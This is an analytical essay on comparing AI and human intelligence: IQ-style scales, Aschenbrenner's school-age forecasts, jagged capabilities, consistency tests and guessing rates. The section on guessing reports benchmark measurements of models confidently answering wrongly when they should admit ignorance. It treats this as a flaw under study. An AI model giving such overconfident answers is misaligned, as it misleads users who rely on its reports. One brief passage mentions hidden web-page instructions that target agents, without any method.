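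The models' average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, so a model's general level predicted its overall results well. But for eight of the ten models, the pattern of strengths and weaknesses showed almost no agreement with the human pattern or ran opposite to it. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The sample included so few people that the human pattern is only roughly known, but the study shows that human results can be a poor guide to a model's results even when other models' results predict them well.

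In a larger study, *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) looked directly at the profiles of AI systems. They had two language models rate how much each of about 19,500 benchmark questions demanded of 18 abilities. They dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the rest into eight. They then estimated these abilities for six Google and OpenAI systems, based on which questions each system had answered correctly.

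The six profiles had similar shapes at different heights, as the simple model would predict. Every system scored high on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, while scores were low for planning, reasoning about the use of objects and keeping track of unseen objects. On the study's logarithmic scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.70 over the eight abilities and Gemini 3 Flash 3.38, while the other four systems averaged between about 2.6 and 2.9. The simple model did not fit perfectly, because the newest systems had improved more in some abilities than in others. In planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next-best system 2.37, but the systems differed relatively little in knowledge and language. Six systems from two companies are also too few to show that all AI systems share the same profile shape.

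The researchers ran into the problem of offsets when they tested their method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had set themselves. Raising all of a system's abilities by one unit and lowering its intercept by one unit leaves its predicted answers unchanged. When the method estimated a separate intercept for each system, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.92 for the shapes of the profiles but only 0.12 for their heights. When all the systems had to share one intercept, the correlation for height rose to 0.98. The simulated systems did share an intercept, so this result shows how well the method recovers height when that assumption is true.

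Prunty and colleagues did not measure human profiles. To put people on the same scale, they would need evidence that people share the intercept and that the rated demands affect people in the same way. They defined the demand levels with a human population in mind, from what most adults can manage to what only a small minority can, but they do not claim that the levels match fixed proportions of people. They also do not assume that level four for one ability is as demanding as level four for another. So a high score for knowledge and a low score for unseen objects do not show how far a system is above people on the first or below them on the second.

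### Equal scores and equal ability

In the simple model, measurement invariance, the condition for comparing scores across groups, comes down to the expected difference between an AI system and a person at the same level:

AI score − human score = (AI offset − human offset) + (AI loading − human loading) × level

Equal scores mean equal levels only if both brackets are zero. If only the loadings match, a gain of ten points represents the same improvement in a person and in an AI system, but a score of 110 can represent very different levels. Correlations among AI systems give no information about the first bracket, because it also concerns people.

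When the offsets differ, correlations found in people can give wrong predictions of a system's scores. If the picture and vocabulary tests correlate at 0.5 in people, then people who score 66 on version 2 of the picture test, as System C does, will average 83 on vocabulary, whereas C scores 130.

Researchers who want to use language models instead of human volunteers to try out new exam questions have found evidence of different offsets. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that difficulties estimated from models' answers can preserve much of the human order, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. In one example the typical error was 1.90, when the true difficulties only ran from −2 to 2. A difference in level, with the models better than the pupils at everything, could explain part of such an error. It would not explain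 a change in the order of difficulty, for which different offsets are the obvious explanation.

Most formal checks of invariance between people and language models have used personality questionnaires, with poor results. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared people with three language models on two established questionnaires and concluded that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar traits in the models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Personality questionnaires have no right answers, so these failures are weak evidence about ability tests. But they show that a model can get ordinary-looking total scores without the structure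 that underlies those scores in people.

Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that an AI system and a person who both score 130 on an IQ test are about equally intelligent. First, developers can specialise a system for the test. Second, a system trained on related material can outscore one that is better at everything else. Third, the spread of human scores sets the size of an IQ point, so a rise from 50 to 55 could be a major advance for an AI system even though it looks small on the human scale.

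Good results on unpublished questions weaken the objections about specialisation and training data, but not the one about norming. Chen considers norming IQ tests on AI systems as a remedy, but an IQ of 130 would then mean different things for a person and a machine.

### What a general level can predict

Of the three guesses a teacher can make from a mental age, only the one about untested abilities partly works for AI systems, and only when comparing them with one another. The average correlation between tests in Ilić and Gignac's sample was 0.73. At that correlation, knowing a model's score on one test reduces the typical error in predicting its score on another by about a third. Their tests had an average standard deviation of 20 points, so the error would fall from about 20 points to 14. At the human correlation of 0.5, it would fall only to about 17.

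The prediction works best for tests similar to those a model has already taken. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found that model rankings had a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The prediction can also fail, as in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, where scores on the picture matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' averages on standard benchmarks.

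Rankings often stay the same when a change to the test alters the scores. *Position* cites a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks. The models' accuracy changed, but their order stayed the same. Later work found this stability only among models trained on the same data. That is a reason for caution when comparing AI systems with each other, and a much stronger reason when comparing them with people.

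A ranking also lacks a natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score built from many benchmarks, to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. A model that gains ten points has improved, but its next ten-point gain may be a larger or smaller improvement.

To predict an actual score on a new test, a forecaster needs the test's offset for AI systems, which requires results from at least a few of them. Before any AI system has taken the test, only the human offset is available. A forecaster who uses it assumes that what people find easy will be easy for AI systems, and the examples of the picture matrices and hidden tokens show how wrong that can be.

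The general factor does not support the guesses about what comes next and how soon, because correlations between scores show which systems are ahead but not the order in which a system acquires its abilities or how fast it will improve. In Krakauer's data, the trend for MMLU rose by 9 percentage points a year and the trend for competition mathematics by 34, although both benchmarks had high loadings on the same general component. The difference was partly due to MMLU scores having less room to rise.

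## Forecasts that give AI a school age

The best-known forecast based on a school age comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in his series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argued that OpenAI's models had gone from the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high schooler in four years, and that another jump of the same size was due by the end of 2027. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI systems would by then be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he meant by artificial general intelligence (AGI).

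### Growth in effective compute

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. An algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result counts as much as doubling the hardware.

For computation he used Epoch AI's estimates, which were about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. The leading companies had stopped publishing their gains in efficiency, so he inferred those from clues such as prices. GPT-4, for instance, cost users about as much at release as GPT-3 had, although it was far more capable. He then projected both trends forward. In orders of magnitude, his figures were:

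| Period | Computation | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 3.5 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 4.5 to 6 |
| Four years after GPT-4 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000, within a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He thought computation would very likely grow by another two orders of magnitude and could plausibly grow by three, and his best guess for algorithms was two. Adding the very likely figure for computation to his guess for algorithms gives four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. He also warned that progress could stall if companies ran out of internet text to train on.

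### Labels for three models

Aschenbrenner described the models' abilities by giving each model a school age, based on how old a child would have to be to impress people in the same way. He called GPT-2 a preschooler because it could string together a few plausible sentences. GPT-3 was an elementary schooler because it could tell longer stories, correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic. GPT-4 was a smart high schooler because it could write sophisticated code, reason through competition mathematics and beat most high schoolers on exams.

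This method is based on a model's best outputs. One of the examples for GPT-2, a paragraph about the American Civil War, was the best of ten attempts. No preschooler could have written it, but Aschenbrenner also noted that GPT-2 could barely count to five, which many preschoolers can do. Binet and Simon's rule for mental age took such failures into account. Aschenbrenner had no fixed set of tests, no rule for weighing successes against failures and no sample of children. GPT-4's label had the best support, since exams such as the SAT show how a candidate ranks among other students. The labels for GPT-2 and GPT-3 rested mainly on sample outputs.

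Aschenbrenner himself called comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and described his own as "highly imperfect". He wrote that GPT-4 was "still somewhat uneven", much better than smart high schoolers at some tasks but unable to do others.

### Toddlers, students and PhDs

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave a similar sequence the same month in a talk at Dartmouth's engineering school. She said GPT-3 had perhaps toddler-level intelligence and GPT-4 was more like a smart high schooler. She expected PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" in the next couple of years, and when the interviewer asked for a date, she said a year and a half.

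Her qualifier matters because a system with PhD-level ability at specific tasks may be poor at everything else. Murati said that existing systems were already at human level in some tasks and below it in many others. Dartmouth's own report, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024), kept the qualifier in its opening lines, and The Decoder kept it in the headline *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. Other headlines omitted it. *GPT-5 will have 'Ph.D.-level' intelligence* (Larsen, 2024) quoted her in full, but its title turned a remark about specific tasks into a general level for a named model. The title of This Week Health's summary of a Mashable article, *OpenAI's GPT-5 Pushed Back To Late 2025, But Promises Ph.D.-Level Abilities*, did the same. In the passage Larsen quoted, Murati named GPT-3 and GPT-4 but not GPT-5.

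OpenAI had also dropped the qualifier by the time it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that using the model felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic", according to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*. A month earlier, Elon Musk had called his company's Grok "better than PhD level in everything", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the BBC that such talk might be mostly marketing.

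There was some evidence for comparing GPT-5 to a person with a PhD. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reported that a version of the model correctly answered 88.4% of the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. People with PhDs in the relevant field get about 80%. On an internal test of knowledge work in more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 did as well as experts or better in roughly half the cases. An average expert would do about that well against another expert, so the result is impressive, but the overall figure doesn't show which tasks GPT-5 did worse on.

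Altman also gave school ages to the older models, and they differ from the earlier ones:

| Model | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Murati, 2024 | Altman, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | elementary schooler | toddler | high school student |
| GPT-4 | smart high schooler | smart high schooler | college student |

Suppose that a toddler is 2, an elementary schooler 8, a high schooler 17 and a college student 20. In the three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, AI's equivalent age rose by 15 years on Murati's labels, nine on Aschenbrenner's and three on Altman's, or five, three and one times as fast as a child's. Altman may have been thinking of the improved GPT-3.5, which would explain part of the difference. Still, extrapolating from these labels would give three different forecasts from three people who knew the models well.

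### Another jump of the same size

Aschenbrenner reasoned that if about five orders of magnitude took AI from GPT-2 to GPT-4, another five would take it equally far beyond GPT-4. To predict where that leads, he needed a scale on which equal distances mean equal gains in ability, and school ages do not provide one. He remarked that AI was developing at roughly three times the pace of a child, which fits about 13 years of growth in four years. Another 13 years would turn a 17-year-old into a 30-year-old, but the average 30-year-old is not an AI researcher and does not outperform a 17-year-old on intelligence tests by as much as a 17-year-old outperforms a 4-year-old. Aschenbrenner therefore switched from ages to an occupation, AI researcher, at the top of his chart, although few people enter it.

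Aschenbrenner's better argument was that past trends had been consistent. OpenAI had found that performance on coding problems improved smoothly as effective compute grew by six orders of magnitude, and he wrote that such trends usually appear once someone finds the right graph. This is good evidence that more compute will bring more ability, but weaker evidence about how much, because whether the steps look equal depends on what is graphed. If three models complete a single step of a task correctly 79%, 89% and 99% of the time, each successive model improves by ten points on one-step tasks. On ten-step tasks, if errors are independent, they succeed 9%, 31% and 90% of the time, so the second improvement is far larger than the first.

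The same gain in a general capability score can correspond to different gains in a particular skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI systems plan machine-learning experiments and compared the results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score built from many benchmarks. Efficiency doubled with every 15.7 points on the index until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and with every 4.6 points after that. A ten-point gain on the index therefore corresponded to multiplying research efficiency by about 1.6 in the earlier period and 4.5 in the later one.

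### Weaknesses that more work would remove

GPT-4 could not do everything a smart high schooler can. Aschenbrenner argued that it had most of the raw intelligence but was "hobbled". For instance, it had to answer without working through the problem first, like a student who may not use scratch paper. He called removing such limits "unhobbling", and as evidence that it worked he cited results on a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The underlying GPT-4 model succeeded 5% of the time. The version that OpenAI released succeeded 20% of the time, and later training, tools and supporting software raised that to nearly 40%.

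These results show only that some weaknesses were removable. If every failure counts as a hobble, "smart high schooler" describes a system that GPT-4 might become after further work, and no failure can count against the label. The label is testable only if someone names the hobbles in advance. Aschenbrenner named several: models had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, did not think before answering and could not work alone for days.

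In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Trent Kannegieter (2024) called the high-schooler label the first "leap of faith" in the argument. A competent high schooler can drive a car or handle customer service, and won't invent court cases for a legal brief. If models were already that smart, he argued, they would be doing much more of this work. Aschenbrenner had compared GPT-4 to a bright employee five minutes into a new job, who lacks only the background. Missing background could explain poor customer service, but it doesn't explain inventing a court case. Kannegieter concluded that putting human and machine growth on one axis hides the differences between them.

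Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the chart's vertical axis her "least favorite Y-axis of all time". In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she described models that answered about half of the GPQA questions but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. She had not tested her three-year-old on the lines, but thought the child could probably manage them within a year while being nowhere close to answering PhD-level questions. Aschenbrenner's list of hobbles did not include this weakness. Toner still thought AI could be very disruptive in the short run and eventually surpass people at most or all things, but that its abilities could be uneven along the way.

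A school age also misleads about learning. A preschooler picks up games, tools and social rules every day and can grow up to be a scientist, whereas GPT-2 learned very little after its training ended. Yet Aschenbrenner's line ends with a system that would join a company and learn the job like a new employee. He explained that this might happen through models that can take in very long documents, but this engineering explanation does not depend on comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler.

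### The record by late 2026

Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year away, but several people have scored his progress. Harris (2026) had Anthropic's Claude do the substantive analysis for *How did Leopold do?* and Google's Gemini criticise it in two rounds. Edison (2026) also relied heavily on Claude to research and draft *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, and estimated that AI had probably written more than 30% of the text. Edison drew on Harris's evaluation as well, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both evaluations are most useful where they cite figures that others can check.

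Edison cites a 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle that roughly supported the compute forecast's predicted pace, although individual models were above or below the trend by up to a factor of about three. Investment exceeded the forecast, while AI revenue fell short of it. The prediction Edison marked as clearly wrong was that freely downloadable models would fade. By June 2026, freely downloadable Chinese models were only about three to six months behind the leaders.

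Aschenbrenner was also right that abilities would keep improving quickly. When the best score on GPQA was about 60%, he expected models to master it within "the next generation or two". Dubach says in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that this took roughly 18 months, and reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason at length before answering, one of the improvements Aschenbrenner had listed.

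Several sceptics made worse forecasts than the people who gave AI a school age. Kannegieter wrote in August 2024 that language models can't reason, and cited their poor results on abstract puzzles and long arithmetic. A year later GPT-5 scored 94.6% on a demanding mathematics competition without tools. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of automating work like their own by 2060. The age labels would have prepared a reader in 2024 for the next two years better than that survey.

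Whether AI can do the work of an AI researcher is harder to settle. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had what it calls an automated research intern. Under human direction, it carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took this acceleration seriously enough to call for companies to slow down voluntarily.

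Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but that systems able to design and develop their own successors are "not there yet". METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier pace. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

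### An AI researcher with gaps

*TasteVal* directly compares AI systems with human researchers on part of their job, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight unpublished research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so that programming skill would not affect the score. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computation on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. A system that matched that attempt's score with half the computation received a multiplier of 2.

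GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a few months after GPT-5, had a multiplier of 0.14 on half of the problems. So when Altman was describing a PhD-level expert in any topic, leading models were probably far less efficient than good researchers at planning AI experiments, even though they could beat specialists on GPQA questions. About a year later, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had overtaken the experts at planning experiments too, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of their cost.

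How fast the AI researcher is "growing up" depends on what one measures, even for the same models working on the same problems. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of how much computation the models used, has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

The pattern of strengths also differs from that of a maturing scientist. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, although its multiplier of 1.68 was close to or above the expert level. The multipliers for single problems often differed by a factor of ten or more, even though all eight problems belonged to one occupation.

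Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly invented component in the 540 AI submissions they classified. They found none in the human submissions either, so this may reflect the short, well-defined problems as much as the models. The problems also came with a clear score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The test also leaves out choosing which problems are worth solving, so while it supports the view that AI can do an important part of a researcher's job very well, it can't show that AI can do the whole job.

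### Pace and order

Aschenbrenner's successful predictions came mostly from trends in computation, algorithms and benchmark scores, and he could have made them without mentioning children. The school-age labels made the speed of progress vivid. They also served as a rough reminder, which many people needed in 2024, that systems would soon move past the level they had just reached.

The labels were a worse guide to the order in which abilities would arrive. A high schooler can do nearly everything a preschooler can, and a PhD student has usually learned to check whether a result is due to chance before outperforming experienced researchers. AI systems answered graduate-level science questions before they could reliably count the crossings of two lines, and they matched experts at planning experiments before they routinely repeated experiments to check the results. Aschenbrenner's good predictions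 about the order came from looking at particular tasks rather than school ages. He suggested that robotics might lag behind office work, and he expected models to become useful agents once they could reason for longer and use a computer.

For dangerous capabilities, too, order matters as well as overall pace. Toner proposed asking in what order abilities will arrive, how much time will separate them, and how intensively people will be able to use each one.

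## Whether AI capabilities are becoming more even

Rating AI systems on a single human scale would do little harm if their unevenness were about to disappear. If they went from worse than people at nearly everything to better at nearly everything within a few years, a label such as "high-school level" would be wrong about many details, but only briefly.

"More even" can mean at least three things. A system may fail at fewer easy tasks. It may become less jagged, meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses moves closer to the human pattern. Or it may more reliably give equally good answers when someone repeats or rewords a question.

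An AI system can become more accurate without becoming more even or more consistent. Suppose people average 95% on a picture test and 50% on a mathematics test. An AI system scores 60% and 50%, and its successor scores 85% and 95%. The successor is more accurate on both tests, but its abilities are more uneven relative to people's. The old system was 35 points below people on pictures and level with them on mathematics, while the new one is 10 points below and 45 points above. Accuracy is also a poor measure of consistency. If someone asks every question four times, a system that always fails the same tenth of the questions answers 90% of them correctly all four times. A system that fails each question at random one time in ten does so for only about 66% of them.

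### Proposed causes

Toner gives four reasons to doubt that unevenness is temporary. One is that success is easier to check in some tasks than in others. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it needs a way to tell success from failure. A computer can check a proof or run a program immediately, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy worked. A simpler example from Toner is planning a child's summer around camps of different lengths, reviews and friends' plans, which isn't intellectually demanding but is hard to turn into a reward. If difficulty in checking is the main cause of unevenness, gaps in mathematics and programming should close before gaps in tasks that depend on judgement.

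Toner's next reason is that some work comes with its context already written down. A programmer can paste a code base into a model's input. By contrast, a colleague of hers who manages research grants at Georgetown works with several awkward portals and partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to email and whom to call. A system built for this job would probably have to be rebuilt for another university. If Toner is right, AI should master software well before office jobs that people find much easier.

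An AI system's reliability also depends on whether anyone is trying to defeat it. Nobody tries to trick the model that helps a scientist with an experiment, but an agent on the open web may read a page where an attacker has hidden instructions, and a military system faces an enemy with strong reasons to make it fail. The same ability could therefore be useful in a laboratory long before it is reliable enough for war.

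The last cause is physical work. Robots can already do some materials research, such as mixing powders and measuring the result. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts that don't quite work and then builds different ones, which is much harder to automate. AI does seem to be getting better at the simpler physical tasks. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can do most of the basic tasks in an early version of the firm's robotics test.

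A system that has mastered every benchmark can still fall short in a particular setting if it lacks context or faces adversaries.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) attributes the unevenness of AI capabilities to missing training data. Text and images record what people do but little of the thinking behind it. The paper lists six abilities that such data captures poorly: metacognition (monitoring one's own work and changing course when it goes wrong), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, finding new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

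In one example, researchers asked three leading models from late 2025 to write a web page for practising three chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of good code, with pieces the user could drag, but they often set up illegal positions, even though the program already loaded a chess library that could have caught the mistake. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, kept using the approach that had failed despite repeated feedback from the researchers.

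If the researchers are right, gaps should close first where developers have plenty of data and good tests, and metacognition, which developers rarely test for, should lag. Among 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of three leading models, the researchers found only two that clearly required one of the neglected abilities. They propose training AI on eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain recordings, though they accept that ordinary AI research may fix the problem first.

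They also looked for signs of missing metacognition in how long a task models can complete, measured by the time it takes people. If a model is equally likely to ruin a task at every minute, the tasks it completes 80% of the time will be about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). Catching and repairing mistakes would lower this ratio. For models, it has stayed at about 0.2 since GPT-4, even though the length of task that the best model completes half the time has grown 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people, the ratio is 0.04. This lower ratio is weak evidence that people monitor themselves better, because a mixture of strong and weak test-takers would also produce a low ratio. The same data imply that people had an 80% success rate only on tasks of about four minutes.

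The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a broader explanation in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). She argues that language models generalise poorly because they learn mostly by predicting text, whereas people learn by acting in the world with bodies and goals of their own. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis a boy had picked were rather small, and every model they tested did substantially worse. If she is right, models should keep failing at tasks that differ enough from their training data. Her explanation is less useful to a forecaster than Toner's list because it gives no order in which the gaps should close.

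### The case that unevenness will pass

Critics of the single scale often cite striking failures, but many of these have not lasted. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, described asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401. A commenter gave the same task to OpenAI's o3, which got the length right. The post also said that Gemini could not beat a Pokémon game, but its author had to add a correction because Gemini had already done so. The same commenter said that o3, released the day after an earlier post about surprising failures, did much better than previous models on that post's examples.

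Another commenter accepted that AI abilities were uneven and arriving in an unusual order, but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, a graph with one axis for intelligence would be roughly right.

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, an essay in an AI newsletter, calls the objection that intelligence has many dimensions a quibble. It borrows from a parody in which sceptics deny that a machine could be larger than a person, because nobody can say whether "human-level largeness" means height, weight or volume. The essay adds that chimps may beat people at a few mental tasks, but their survival still depends on people.

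Both arguments are strong about the long run but weaker about the years that most forecasts cover. Aschenbrenner's forecast ran for three and a half years, so all of it could fall inside a five-year transition. The essay defines artificial general intelligence as the point at which nobody can find a way that AI is less capable than people. This rules out any remaining weaknesses relative to people by definition, but it doesn't help predict when AI will reach that point. A reader replying below the essay predicts that AI systems of any skill level will still do some things that look "incredibly dumb", although they may learn to avoid situations that expose their weaknesses, as people do when they turn on the lights in a dark room.

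The disappearance of a famous failure also doesn't show that AI capabilities have become more even. People pick such examples because current models fail them, so the next models will usually do better, and critics can then find new failures. A fairer test would be to collect many easy questions that today's models get wrong and give them to later models.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

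Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did roughly this at Google. They started with AI mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then added three variants of each question with the same logic, which made 136 families of four, or 544 questions. More than half include an image. They gave the exam to 18 models, 16 of which came out after the questions had been collected.

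Every model answered every question six times. The test for consistency is whether it would get a whole family right on four tries per question, 16 answers in all. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers picked at random are all correct is:

c × (c − 1) × (c − 2) × (c − 3) ÷ 360

One wrong answer in six cuts this chance to a third. A family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions.

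The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. Weaker models fell much further, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite dropping from 69% to 19%.

The best model is already very consistent when it tries the same question repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so nearly all its errors are on questions it gets wrong every time. For Flash-Lite, the figures were 84% and 53%. Consistency may be improving more slowly in longer work. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues, which found that AI agents' consistency improved more slowly than their accuracy.

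In one family of reworded questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but failures on the other three were rare. More generally, a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail other versions of it. This is evidence against missing abilities as the explanation for these errors, because a model that could not judge spatial relations at all should fail all four variants.

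These results don't show that the models are less reliable than people. Four people answered each original question, and the team kept only the questions that at least three of them solved. Even on those, people were right only 91% of the time. Nobody was asked for 16 answers in a row, but if people's errors were independent, someone with 91% accuracy would get all 16 right only about a fifth of the time.

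The models' order of difficulty, however, was the reverse of people's. On the 315 original questions, from which the team chose the final set, people scored lowest in mathematics and rule-following, at 76%, and highest in vision, at 84%. On the final set, the 18 models scored 98% in mathematics and rule-following and 83% in vision. Only the order is comparable because the two sets of questions differ, but the five models used in writing the questions showed the same order as the 18 when tested on all 315.

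An AI judge classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second judge classified 72% that way. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning hardly helped with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high effort, its consistency score rose only from 67% to 70% on vision, compared with a rise from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following.

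Most of the proposed causes would not have predicted this. Counting mugs is easy to check, the picture contains all the necessary context, no adversary is present, and nothing has to be moved. Mineault and colleagues even list visual perception among the abilities that AI has mastered. Mitchell's emphasis on training with language fits better. But the weakness is also shrinking quickly, as the consistency scores of two pairs of successive models show:

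| Model | Mathematics and rule-following | Vision | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% | 40.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% | 20.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% | 18.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% | 8.1 |

Each score is uncertain by up to about 13 points, but the difference halved in both pairs, and the two OpenAI models were only about two months apart. This is good evidence for the view that the gaps will close. But the test has a maximum score, so the difference has to shrink once the stronger subject nears 100%.

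### Guessing

A system can also be uneven in how it handles questions it can't answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks for facts from many fields and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. Its more capable successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rate of 11%, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), but 4% at medium effort.

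A model's general level does not reliably predict its guessing rate. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 57 and 60 on the firm's overall index, yet Sol's guessing rate was five times Carbon's. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates, at 8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the steadiest model on Humanity's First Exam, guessed more than half the time when it did not know a fact.

A model can have a high guessing rate and still answer most questions correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Carbon had the best overall score on the test in October. Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken first place with a score of 67. The test rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so if the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it got about 12% wrong. That would be a guessing rate of over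 half, because the rate covers only the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly.

Training probably explains much of the variation. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it launched the test that most other tests give no marks for admitting ignorance, which rewards developers for building models that always attempt an answer. Recognising the limits of one's own knowledge is part of metacognition, and Argon's 4% suggests that developers can improve at least this part without brain recordings. OpenAI has made progress too. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then changed the questions in October, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that the rate has risen.

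### A rising ceiling

While models got better at counting mugs, they also moved further ahead of people in other areas. By late 2026, AI systems could solve nearly all the problems in the hardest mathematics benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's index. Kelly and colleagues contrast AI's blunders on their exam with its formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, two of the most famous problems in mathematics.

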